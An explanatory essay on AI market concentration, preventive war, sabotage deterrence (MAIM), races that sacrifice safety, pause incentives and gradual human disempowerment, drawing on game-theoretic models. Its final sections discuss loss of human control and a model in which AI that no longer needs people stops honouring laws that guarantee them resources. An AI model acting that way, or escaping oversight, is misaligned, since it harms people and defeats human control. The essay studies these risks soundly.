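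Corrigan, who works at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), expects the industry to become less competitive. Large technology companies control computing infrastructure, data, models and the channels through which products reach customers, and they can use any of these to hold back a rival. Goldstein and Salib name Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra among the economists who have also warned of concentration, but object that this work predates reasoning models and DeepSeek's success. That is a fair criticism of any forecast that relied on user data or ignored firms that follow the leaders, but it doesn't apply to Corrigan, who wrote in May 2025 and discusses DeepSeek.

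The two sides disagree partly because they look at different markets. Goldstein and Salib deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, and agree that those markets are more concentrated than the market for AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic entered that market successfully, but with investment from large technology companies, and they rent most of their computers from such companies. Nearly every developer also depends on chips from TSMC in Taiwan, which uses machines from ASML. Four developers can therefore compete fiercely while all depending on the same supplier. New entry may weaken some of these suppliers, as Google has weakened Nvidia by designing its own chips to replace Nvidia's.

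Both sides accept that innovation is strongest under moderate competition, because a monopolist has little reason to innovate and a firm gains little from inventions that everyone immediately copies. Goldstein and Salib think that about four leaders with many followers may be close to ideal, so they think governments should leave the market alone for now. Corrigan thinks governments should act before the present leaders become entrenched. Waiting is better if a mistake is easy to correct later, as it more or less was with AT&T. An easy correction would be much less certain if a leader could use AI to extend its lead quickly or resist regulation.

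Corrigan also warns that if a few developers build nearly identical systems, those systems could share weaknesses. Several competing firms would then offer less protection against a loss of human control than if their systems differed, because a method that failed at one firm might fail at all of them.

### Market power and the power to coerce

A firm has market power if it can raise its prices without losing its customers. It has the power to coerce if it can make others obey by threatening to harm them. A drug company with the only treatment for a disease has a lot of market power but can't overthrow a government. The East India Company also had the power to coerce, and it overthrew Indian rulers.

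Goldstein and Salib describe a future in which four AI companies have no market power but are still "immensely powerful". By 2045, the world economy has grown from $110 trillion to $672 trillion a year. The four companies have automated about 6 per cent of it and take in $10 trillion each. Competition has cut their profit margins to 1 per cent, like those of a grocery chain, so each makes only $100 billion in profit.

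Each company takes in only about 1.5 per cent of world output, but this could understate its power because output measures what customers pay. If competition makes AI labour very cheap, AI could do a large part of the world's work and account for only a small part of its spending. Market shares and profits could therefore look harmless while everybody else depended on systems run by a few companies. Antitrust courts would not find the higher prices or worse products that they mostly look for.

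Competition between AI developers weakens a company's threat to cut off a customer's AI if the customer can switch to another developer within days. Switching is harder when the customer has built its whole operation around one system, or when all the developers rely on the same chip supplier. Being able to switch developers does not protect a government from a company that uses its AI to break into the government's computers.

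## Whether rivals can act before a lead becomes decisive

A state that could resist a leader this year may be too weak to do so next year. In Niou and Ordeshook's model of growing resources, the weaker countries foresee this and take what they need from the leader in time. Real governments would have to decide whether to attack, sabotage or embargo a rival while its dominance was still only a forecast.

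### Why a promise may not be enough

War destroys things that both sides want, so there is usually a peaceful division that both would prefer. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem, which arises because a state growing stronger can't credibly promise not to use its strength later.

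Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when this leads to war. In an example with invented numbers, two states divide 100 units of income every year. If they fight, the winner takes all the income for good, but the war permanently reduces it to 80 units a year. Each state has an even chance of winning if they fight now, but from next year on, one of them will have only a 10 per cent chance.

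If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 80 units, or 40 a year. If it waits, the rising state will have a 90 per cent chance of winning. The rising state could then expect 72 units a year from a war and won't accept less, which leaves at most 28 for the declining state. The rising state could try to prevent war now by giving the declining state all 100 units this year. Peace would then bring the declining state 60 units more than war in the first year but 12 fewer in every later year. If the declining state looks more than six years ahead, it would do better to fight.

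A permanent equal split would give each state 50 units a year, which both would prefer to the 40 they can expect from war today. The rising state may offer this split sincerely, but it will be able to get more once it is stronger, and nobody can force it to keep its word.

With this change in power, a very patient state prefers war if war would destroy less than about 29 per cent of the income. The speed of the change also matters. If the declining state's chance of winning fell by only 4 percentage points a year, it could wait a year and still have a 46 per cent chance of winning. The rising state would then have to compensate it for only one year's decline at a time, and could do so. Powell therefore traces wars of this kind to shifts in power that are both large and rapid.

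The declining state in the example fears, as Fearon puts it, the peace it will have to accept later, even though it doesn't expect anyone to attack it. In 1914, German leaders worried that a stronger Russia would pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans, even if it never invaded Germany. Fearon thinks this made them more willing to risk war but doubts that it caused the war by itself. A government might similarly try to stop a rival's AI project because it expected worse terms on trade or territory.

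More openness would not solve the problem, because both states in the example already know everything about each other. Openness can even make war more likely. Powell points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew more certain of what Hitler wanted.

A rising state can sometimes avoid a war by giving away some sources of its strength. European powers that gained territory were expected to let others make matching gains, and Fearon suggests that this practice reduced the motive for preventive war. A leader in AI could similarly share chips or access to its models. But such transfers also make the recipient more dangerous. In 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union a few small islands, largely because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more, and the Soviet Union then invaded.

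### The American nuclear monopoly

To stop a leader in time, rivals have to notice its lead, agree on what consequences it will have, and have both the means to stop it and enough time to use them. If each of these four conditions independently had an 80 per cent chance of being met, the chance of meeting them all would be only 41 per cent. In practice they are connected. Early warning leaves more time to act, but early evidence is usually weaker, so governments are less likely to agree on what it means.

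Soviet spies reported on the American atomic bomb project years before the first test in July 1945. But the Soviet Union was fighting Germany as an ally of the United States and had no realistic way to stop the work, so it used what its spies learnt to build its own bomb.

The United States then had a nuclear monopoly and had to decide whether to use force to keep it. Winston Churchill liked the idea of striking before Stalin had the bomb, according to the newsletter article *How the West Almost Turned the Cold War Hot*. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy. *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950* (Gentile, 2000) describes airpower theorists who saw a great advantage in attacking first, since there was no complete defence against bombers. One general advised attacking first to avoid being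 attacked.

The United States was much less able to do this than its monopoly suggests. It had nine atomic bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 two years later, and its bombers could not reach many major Soviet cities. In May 1949, a committee set up by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed forces, concluded that atomic attacks on 70 cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The Soviet army could also retaliate in Europe. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Nitze's "Bludgeon"* quotes the Joint Chiefs' view that the Soviet army could overrun most of Western Europe in a 1950 war.

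There were moral and political objections as well. NSC-68, the American strategy paper of April 1950, said a surprise attack would be repugnant to many Americans and was unlikely to make the Soviet government surrender. In August 1950, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, suggested in a speech that the United States start a war to compel peace, and the State Department quickly disowned the speech.

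American officials also thought they had more time. In July 1949, American intelligence still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one on 29 August. Stalin had given the project top priority after Hiroshima, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had worked on the American bomb, had supplied details of its design, which the first Soviet bomb closely followed.

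The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years without leading to world domination, and it ended because a rival copied the technology. This is some evidence that a leader may not fully use a temporary advantage. But it is hard to tell how much American restraint was due to principle rather than a shortage of bombs. The United States had to make each bomb in a factory, while an AI developer can copy a finished model onto every chip it has. If a lead in AI lasted only months, a forecast of when rivals would catch up would be useless if it were off by four years.

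### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for dominance could expect its rivals to sabotage the project, through anything from covert cyberattacks to military strikes on data centres. Unlike in nuclear deterrence, where states threaten to punish an attack after it has happened, rivals threaten to stop the project before it is finished, so they only have to set it back.

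Hendrycks and colleagues think this already describes the situation between the great powers, because large AI projects are easy to disrupt. They want to make it more stable by building data centres far from cities, agreeing on how a dispute would escalate, and distinguishing bids for dominance from ordinary uses of AI. If this worked, it would prevent the large, rapid shift in power that creates the commitment problem. It might even cap the total, since no rival could safely build AI beyond a certain level.

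One objection is that rivals may not notice the danger in time. Outsiders can estimate the size of a data centre, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that they can't easily tell what algorithms it is running, particularly if developers keep their best models to themselves. Defenders of MAIM reply that spies can find this out, since AI companies are not good at keeping secrets from foreign governments. That is plausible while thousands of people work on leading models, but less so as AI takes over more of the research and fewer people know what is happening.

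It is also unclear what would count as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues are most concerned about AI that does AI research without people, which could set off very rapid progress. But research is being automated gradually. OpenAI's agents, for example, already complete some research tasks but fail at many others. Governments could therefore disagree about how much automation is too much.

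Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, writes in a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that a precise red line makes a threat more credible but also lets a rival see how far it can safely go. He adds that leaders tend to dislike precise commitments because they want to keep their options open, and that they have often failed to carry out such threats.

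States can also make their AI projects harder to stop. Mueller lists active defences, concealment, stronger facilities and spare capacity, including in allied countries. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that burying a large data centre would add years to its construction, and that rivals could act before it was ready. This reply is good for underground data centres but weaker for computing spread over many sites. If a project used ten equal sites and lost two, it would keep 80 per cent of its compute. If it then grew as fast as the world's AI compute has been growing, it would regain its former size in just over two months.

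Sabotage could also lead to war. Mueller doubts that the threat of similar damage in return would deter a state that was losing the race, since that state might gladly give up its own AI projects to stop a more advanced one. A threat of much greater retaliation is less believable when the original attack was small. Hendrycks and colleagues stress that states could start with espionage and covert sabotage, well short of military strikes. Secrecy makes a limited attack less provocative, but it also makes the attack harder to deter, because an attacker that expects to stay hidden may not fear retaliation at all.

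China may not want to sabotage American AI. Mueller suggests that it might prefer to let American companies do the expensive pioneering work, then copy the results and put them to better use. In that case, sabotage would destroy research that China hoped to steal.

Fearon, who described the commitment problem in 1995, thinks AI is unlikely to create such a large shift in power between nuclear states. He argues in a chapter of the same collection that the leading state would need to destroy nearly all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. Either plan would depend on thousands of steps that nobody could test together in advance, and the rival could respond with decoys, better-hidden weapons or other delivery methods. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with America's, yet its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

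In the numerical example, if war would destroy 90 per cent of the 100 units of annual income, the declining state could expect only 5 units a year from fighting now. Its stronger rival could expect only 9 from fighting later, so peace could leave the declining state with up to 91. But if the rival were certain it could win later without any damage, it could demand all 100. A patient enough declining state might then prefer even a terrible war now. The case for preventive action therefore depends heavily on whether AI could overcome nuclear deterrence.

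Fearon's argument is persuasive about the near future, but leaders may not believe it. As Mueller emphasises, governments act on what they expect AI to do. A government could therefore start a war to prevent an advantage that its rival would never have gained.

### Whether racing for dominance invites attack

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual case for racing to build superintelligence undermines itself. Supporters of racing assume that the first state with superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage, and that other states know this. If both assumptions are true, those other states have good reason to attack the project before it succeeds.

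A state could avoid this danger if its rivals didn't understand what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing, so the state would have much less reason to race. It could also try to keep its progress secret, though Katzke and Futerman think this is unlikely to work given the energy, equipment and people involved. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win themselves. That would require a very close race, in which the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

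Good security doesn't solve the problem either. If it stops rivals from keeping up by stealing the research, an attack may be their only way to avoid falling behind. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the states that were behind regularly entered direct military conflict.

One argument is that a slow advance would give rivals plenty of warning, so only a very rapid one is likely to produce a decisive advantage. This partly answers the worry that one country might gradually outgrow the rest. But if a country grows by selling useful products, its rivals may have clear warning and still find no convenient moment to attack.

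The danger of racing does not guarantee that states will hold back, either. In one of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 per cent risk that China will build it and either lose control of it or gain a decisive advantage. If the United States considers all these outcomes equally bad, it will choose to build.

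Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that states could agree to hold back, because each would prefer restraint if it trusted the other to do the same. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11 per cent chance that the other will. But this threshold depends on how much a state gains by racing alone. If it got 9 instead of 2, the chance would have to be more than 50 per cent.

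### Which signals can reassure a rival

Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the sabotage strategy by arguing that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them." *Demonstrating Restraint* objects that a leading state might be able to earn some of that trust. It considers how the United States could show that it would not threaten another country's survival, even if its AI made that easy.

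The report adapts four games from the theory of signalling. In each, a leader is about to gain a decisive advantage over a rival. The leader may be restrained, with no wish to dominate, or aggressive, and the rival can't tell which. The leader can send a costly signal of restraint, and the rival then either attacks or waits. If the rival waits, the leader gains its advantage and decides whether to use it.

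Suppose each side would lose 30 in a preventive war, and an aggressive leader would gain 100 by dominating its rival. The four games differ in when the leader incurs the loss from its signal.

| Type of signal | Example | When the leader pays | Cost needed to reassure the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | A public promise | Only if it breaks the promise | At least 100 |
| Sunk cost | Money spent now | Now, whatever it does later | No amount works |
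| Installment cost | Regular future payments | Later, whatever it does | No amount works |
| Reducible cost | A refundable deposit | Now, with a refund if it shows restraint | At least 100 |

Sunk and installment costs fail because an aggressive leader gains more than a restrained one from avoiding a war. A restrained leader would accept a cost of at most 30 to prevent a war. An aggressive leader would accept up to 130, because it would avoid the war and then gain 100 by dominating its rival. An aggressive leader would therefore accept any cost that a restrained one would, so accepting the cost doesn't show restraint. These costs also give the leader no reason to behave well later, since they don't depend on what it does.

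Signals that tie the leader's hands or carry reducible costs can work because the leader loses something if it attacks. They don't reveal whether the leader is restrained, since an aggressive leader will usually send the same signal to avoid a war. But if the leader would lose at least as much as it would gain by attacking, it has no reason to attack, and the rival can feel safe without knowing its intentions.

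It is hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise large enough to deter a leading state. Voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country benefits. Other states can normally respond by withholding trade or cooperation, but a country that has outgrown them may not care. A financial penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made many times richer.

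A deposit avoids some of these difficulties. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the United States could keep many of its chips in a country it doesn't control and use them over the internet. That country could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. Since the chips would stay there indefinitely, the United States couldn't wait to get its deposit back and then attack. It might still try to take the chips by force, but it would have to do so while also attacking its rival. A government that worries about theft and sabotage would probably be very reluctant to keep its chips there.

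A leader's intentions can also change after it has sent a signal, for example because of an election. Suppose a rival would lose ten times as much from being dominated as from fighting a preventive war. It would then expect to lose less by attacking if it saw more than a 10 per cent chance that a restrained leader would turn aggressive and use its advantage. A penalty large enough to restrain any future government would solve this problem, but nobody knows how much a future government might want to dominate.

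A leader could try to make itself unable to attack its rivals, rather than making an attack less worthwhile. It might build AI that refuses to help with an attack, or weapons that work only in self-defence. Rivals would then have to verify that it had no AI or weapons without these limits, and that its AI would not help build a less restricted successor.

Special hardware might help with some of this checking. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing AI chips in tamper-proof cases with a second processor that can confirm how their owners use them. A state could then prove that it had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing how the model works. It could also give a rival permanent use of its best model on chips in the rival's own territory, which would reduce the shift in power directly.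 But the hardware would have to withstand tampering by governments, and Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to be less secure.

Weaker signals may be enough if the rival is unsure that it is in danger. It may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the leader will gain one, or that the leader would use it. If it gives each of these three events an independent 50 per cent chance, it faces a 12.5 per cent chance of losing 300. Its expected loss is then 37.5, which is worse than the 30 it would lose in a preventive war. If a signal lowers its estimate that the leader would use the advantage from 50 to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to 22.5 and the rival does better to wait. But if a breakthrough then convinces it that the leader will certainly gain a decisive advantage if one is possible, the expected loss rises to 45 and the signal is no longer enough.

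## How rivalry can raise the total instead of capping it

A state that can't trust the leading state and doesn't dare attack it can still try to keep up. If it succeeds, neither side gets far ahead, so each one's share of power stays limited. But both may build far more than either would have alone, and take risks neither would otherwise take.

### What equal rivals spend

Suppose n equal rivals compete for a prize worth V. Each chooses an effort F, and its chance of winning is its own F^m divided by the sum of everybody's, which extends the contest success function to n sides. If they all put in the same F, one more unit raises a rival's chance of winning by m(n − 1)/(n²F). Each adds effort until the last unit brings in only as much as it costs:

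mV(n − 1) / (n²F) = 1

Solving for F and multiplying by n gives the rivals' total effort, a formula that Corchón derives in *The theory of contests*:

mV(n − 1) / n

The table shows the results for a prize of 100 when m is 1.

| Rivals | Each spends | Together they spend | Each one's chance of winning | Each one's average gain after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 3 | 22 | 67 | 33% | 11 |
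| 5 | 16 | 80 | 20% | 4 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 10% | 1 |

With more rivals, each one spends less and wins less often, but total spending goes up. Most of this spending cancels out. If five rivals each cut their spending from 16 to 8, they would each save 8 and still win a fifth of the time. But any one of them could then gain by spending more, so the cut wouldn't last without an agreement.

The formula fails when a contest is too decisive, meaning that m is above n/(n − 1), which is 2 for two rivals and 1.25 for five. The rivals would then together spend more than the prize is worth, and each would do better to stay out. At exactly that limit, their combined spending equals the value of the prize.

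Rivals spend less in total when their costs are unequal. If m is 1 and effort costs one of two rivals three times as much as the other, they spend a total of 37.5 instead of 50, and the rival with lower costs wins 75 per cent of the time. Helping the weaker side catch up would limit the stronger side's share more tightly, but it would also raise total spending.

A bigger prize also attracts more rivals. In Corchón's model, outsiders choose between joining the contest and earning a living elsewhere. If each could earn 4 elsewhere, five compete for a prize of 100 and spend 16 each. When the prize is 400, ten compete and spend 36 each.

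Spending on chips, weapons or research leaves something behind, unlike the spending in these examples, which is a pure loss, like lawyers' fees. The world's AI compute has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and no company has come close to owning half of it. We would expect this if rivals were matching one another's spending to compete for a growing prize. But a single company facing the same customer demand might also have built a lot of compute.

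### How fighting in Europe made weapons cheaper

No state conquered Europe in the three centuries before 1815, but European states conquered much of the rest of the world. In History News Network's interview *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, the economic historian Philip Hoffman says they conquered 84 per cent of the globe between 1492 and 1914.

Hoffman (2006), in *Why Is It That Europeans Ended Up Conquering the Rest of the Globe?*, argues that the likely cause of the conquest was a tournament among western European rulers. The model adds learning by doing to a contest like the one above. Armies improve their weapons and tactics by using them, so rulers who put more into fighting discover more. Their enemies then copy the improvements, and both sides start the next war with better weapons and tactics.

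The economist Dietz Vollrath, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, counts four conditions for rapid progress in the model. Rulers must fight often, spend heavily on war, use gunpowder in particular, and be able to copy one another. Copying was easy in western Europe because attempts to stop gunsmiths from selling their skills abroad mostly failed.

Hoffman's evidence includes the price of weapons. In England, the price of a pistol relative to a spade fell by 83 per cent between 1556 and 1706. Spades are a useful comparison because they also took metal and labour to make, so changes in those costs would have affected both prices. After allowing for such costs more carefully, Hoffman estimated that productivity in making weapons rose by 0.8 to 1.1 per cent a year, roughly the pace of the Industrial Revolution. This estimate leaves out improvements in tactics, supply and discipline.

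Other regions met only some of the conditions. According to a review of Hoffman's book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, China collected little in taxes and spent much of its military budget on defence against nomads, so its investment in gunpowder weapons was uneven. By 1800 a musket cost three to nine times as much relative to food in China as in England or France. Eighteenth-century India had constant war, a lively market for arms and rulers who quickly adopted new weapons, but most advances came from Europeans. In Hoffman's account, Indian rulers found it too hard to raise money for war.

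India shows that frequent war was not enough. But falling prices don't prove that war caused the improvements, since larger workshops or civilian demand for guns could also have lowered them. Guns alone didn't win the empires either, because disease killed a large part of the population of the Americas, and many of the later conquests relied on industrial technology.

If Hoffman is even partly right, rivalry among European states limited each one's share of power within Europe but helped increase the power they could all use against the rest of the world. AI developers face similar conditions. They compete constantly, spend enormous sums on the same technology and copy one another within months. Competing also brings them revenue, whereas wars regularly pushed European kings towards bankruptcy, so a lack of money may slow AI developers less.

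### When speed costs safety

Rivals can also go faster by taking less care. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in 2016, and much of the later work on AI races builds on their paper. In their model, each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds powerful AI first, and its safety level is the chance that it avoids a disaster. Winning safely is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0 to everyone, and seeing a rival win safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage.

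Suppose two teams both know that the leader's capability is 0.3 higher, and W is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, the follower can overtake it by choosing just under 0.5. That is worth nearly 0.5 to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth only 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4. So the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.6, the lead divided by W, at which point the follower no longer gains by overtaking. The chance of disaster is then 40 per cent. If W is 1, so that a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster, the chance is 70 per cent.

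More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the best two. If capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1 and W is 1, the average chance of disaster is 67 per cent with two teams and 83 per cent with five. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, so that ability counts for more than cutting corners, the two-team figure falls to 23 per cent. The scale is arbitrary, so these figures aren't estimates of real risk, but they show how strongly the chance of disaster depends on the value of speed.

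Armstrong and colleagues also found that information about a rival's progress can make a race more dangerous, because a follower that knows how far behind it is can tell how much safety to sacrifice to catch up.

Whether states race depends on how the gain from coming first compares with the danger. In a RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) consider two countries that each choose between careful and accelerated development. Suppose reaching AGI first is worth 100, reaching it second is worth 20, and a careful country facing an accelerating one has a 30 per cent chance of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which represents the added risk of catastrophe.

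A country that accelerates while its rival stays careful raises its chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 16. The general formula for this gain is

(0.5 − x)(A − B)

where A and B are the values of coming first and second, and x is the careful country's chance. If c is 10, accelerating pays whatever the rival does, and both countries end up with 50 when they could have had 60. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 25, each country prefers to stay careful as long as the other does, but it has to be at least 64 per cent sure that the other will.

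Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however large c is, because the model assumes that a single accelerating country is enough to create the full danger, so the other can't make itself safer by holding back. Abraham and colleagues note that the countries' choices could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one.

In a second version, the countries keep developing AI until one of them reaches AGI, and earn something in every round until then. If c is 10 and there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, careful development is an equilibrium as long as it earns at least 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone would. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn at least 6 more. Restraint therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer. Careful development also seems unlikely to earn more in the meantime, since better models bring in so much revenue, unless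 accidents or regulation made haste expensive.

Two countries can do better if each threatens to race permanently once the other cheats. When AGI is distant enough, this threat can keep both careful as long as they are better off both being careful than both accelerating. But it works only if each can tell when the other has cheated.

### Which gaps leave room for a bargain

In the 2016 model, a larger known lead makes a race safer. But in a preliminary draft of *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) found that a lead can be too large for the two sides to agree not to race.

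In one model, a leader and a laggard make useful discoveries one at a time until one side reaches "transformative AI", a breakthrough that ends the race. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both. The leader can offer the laggard one older discovery for each new one it makes, as long as the laggard does no research of its own. If either side breaks the bargain, both go back to racing.

When ordinary discoveries are worth little, a laggard that is far enough behind gives up with or without a bargain. When they are worth more, it keeps researching even if it has almost no chance of reaching the breakthrough first. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a laggard one discovery behind refuses the bargain because it might still win, while a leader three or more ahead feels safe enough to refuse. Both accept only when the gap is exactly two. If ordinary discoveries are valuable enough,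 there is no gap at which both accept.

Higher stakes can make agreement easier, an exception to the usual finding that a bigger prize makes races worse. When Stafford and Trager reduced the penalty for losing the race from 4 to 1 in the same example, the bargain failed at every gap because the leader no longer feared losing enough to share anything.

Sharing discoveries can also succeed where paying the laggard to stop researching would fail. A laggard that stops researching falls further behind, and eventually the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard foresees this and refuses the money. Sharing keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can always threaten to start racing again.

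The model's real-world counterpart is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came before the United Nations in 1968. It offered countries help with civilian nuclear technology if they renounced nuclear weapons. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, though about 40 could build them. Stafford and Trager accept that allies' security guarantees partly explain why so few have them, and they cite evidence that civilian help made some countries more likely to seek a bomb. A bargain over transformative AI would also have to come before anyone had built it, whereas the effects of nuclear weapons were already known when the treaty was written.

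Under such a bargain, the leader is certain to reach transformative AI first. The laggard gets a safer world and a steady supply of older technology, but gives up its chance to stop the leader from gaining the largest advantage. The bargain makes the race less dangerous by weakening the cap on the leader's share of power, and the leader's research continues.

### When self-interest favours a pause

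A state might hold back without payment if it feared the technology enough. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that a moratorium on superintelligence can serve each state's own interest. Unlike the 2016 model, its model allows a loss of control to be far worse than losing the race.

In the model, two states each choose to race or pause. A racing state that wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its AI, which would be catastrophic for both. A pausing state takes every precaution, so it is slower but runs no such risk if it wins. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If C is 3, a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good. The model also includes uncertainty about what it would take to build superintelligence. When that uncertainty is low, a little extra speed is very likely to decide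 who wins.

The formulas in the paper give these thresholds for two equally capable states:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty | Pause if the rival also pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low (0.1) | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | Low (0.1) | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |
| 1 | Moderate (0.2) | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they can settle on either racing or pausing, depending on whether they trust each other. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. A smaller winner's advantage or more uncertainty lowers both thresholds.

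The second threshold is so high because pausing alone does fairly little for safety. It reduces a state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent but the chance of catastrophe only from 15 to 12 per cent. That small gain in safety is the main difference from Abraham and colleagues' model, in which a country that holds back alone gains none. A state that believed its restraint made no difference to safety would race if its rival did, even if it thought the result could be extinction.

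The results change again when one state is ahead. Suppose the front-runner would win 90 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, with W at 1 and low uncertainty. The front-runner pauses whatever its rival does once C is above about 1, but the laggard doesn't pause until C is above 3.7. Between these values, the front-runner pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Above 3.7, both pause without having to rely on each other's promises.

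The results are sensitive to the 15 per cent risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. If racing gave the same speed advantage but carried a risk of only 5 per cent, the thresholds in the first row would rise to 6.8 and 32. A government that trusted its own engineers to keep the risk low could therefore accept the model and still choose to race.

Leaders' beliefs about C matter as much as its true value. Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, and cite open letters from researchers, new government institutes for AI safety and a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI posed risks to humanity. Most of this evidence dates from 2023 and 2024, and it shows that people are worried, but not that they would rather lose to a rival than run the risk. Two of the paper's seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life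 Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. The paper nevertheless concludes that competition still dominates.

A pause in this model doesn't cap the total either, because both states keep developing superintelligence carefully and one of them eventually gets it. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to be harder to reach with more than two states.

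### Losing influence without losing the race

All of these models treat a state as a single player whose choices reflect what its people or leaders want. Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that competition could slowly make this assumption false. Their argument doesn't depend on a sudden jump in AI ability or on AI systems conspiring to seize power.

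Governments currently need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have to take some account of what people want. If AI can do most of the work better or more cheaply, an organisation that keeps people in those jobs falls behind one that doesn't. As people become less necessary, they have less influence to resist further replacement. Losing influence in one area can also reduce it in another, for instance when companies that no longer depend on workers use their money to change the law. People could lose influence in these ways even if every rival kept the same share of power relative to the others.

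Armies have an especially strong reason to replace people with AI, because a slow decision can lose a battle. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) expects commanders to conclude that AI should take over from human operators, after which operations may become too complex for anyone to oversee. It suggests that each country might want its adversaries to keep humans in control of their weapons. If both sides demanded this, they could agree to a limit that neither would accept alone.

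Companies face a similar pressure when they decide how much of an AI system's work to check. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating a task keeps falling, while the cost of checking it depends on scarce human time. Suppose checking a piece of work costs $3 and prevents an average of $5 in harm, $2 of it to the company and $3 to other people. The company saves $1 on average by not checking, and a competitor that does check has higher costs. Automation also removes the junior jobs where people learn to check work well. Using AI to check AI is cheaper, but the two systems may share the same blind spots.

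Critics doubt that people would lose control if their AI did what they wanted. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* contends that the convincing arguments for such a loss of control rely either on AI with the wrong goals or on a few people taking power from the rest. It guesses that any other route is about ten times less likely than those two dangers. It adds that handing decisions to well-designed AI could be an improvement, since humans are often selfish and incompetent. It also argues that people could deal with problems as they appeared, for example by owning shares in the new economy and having AI advisers invest for them.

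Defenders answer that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can recover by working, which wouldn't be possible if their labour were worth nothing. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerement* adds that companies and states would have AI too. For illustration, it assigns 60 per cent of the world's capacity to pursue goals to individual people, 20 per cent to companies and 20 per cent to states. If AI then tripled people's capacity but increased that of companies and states tenfold, people's share would fall to 31 per cent, even though they could do more than before.

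The two sides also disagree about whether formal authority protects anyone. The British tax office still collects revenue in the king's name, though the king has no say in how the government spends it. Critics point out that Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were executed, and that later monarchs gave up power partly because they knew this. The example is therefore weak evidence that people in charge would fail to notice they were losing control, but it does show that a title can long outlast the power that came with it.

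Another objection is that AI could make the economy so large that people would live well on a tiny part of it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) replies that people still need land, food and energy, which AI systems may want as well. It also considers laws that would guarantee people a share. If AI neither depends on people nor cares about them, it obeys such laws only while it would lose more by breaking them than it would gain by taking the share. Suppose people need 5 per cent of all resources. If AI would lose 3 per cent by doing without people and 4 per cent in the conflict, its total loss of 7 per cent would exceed its gain, so the law holds. Once AI no longer needs people, it would lose only 4 per cent to gain 5, so the law fails.

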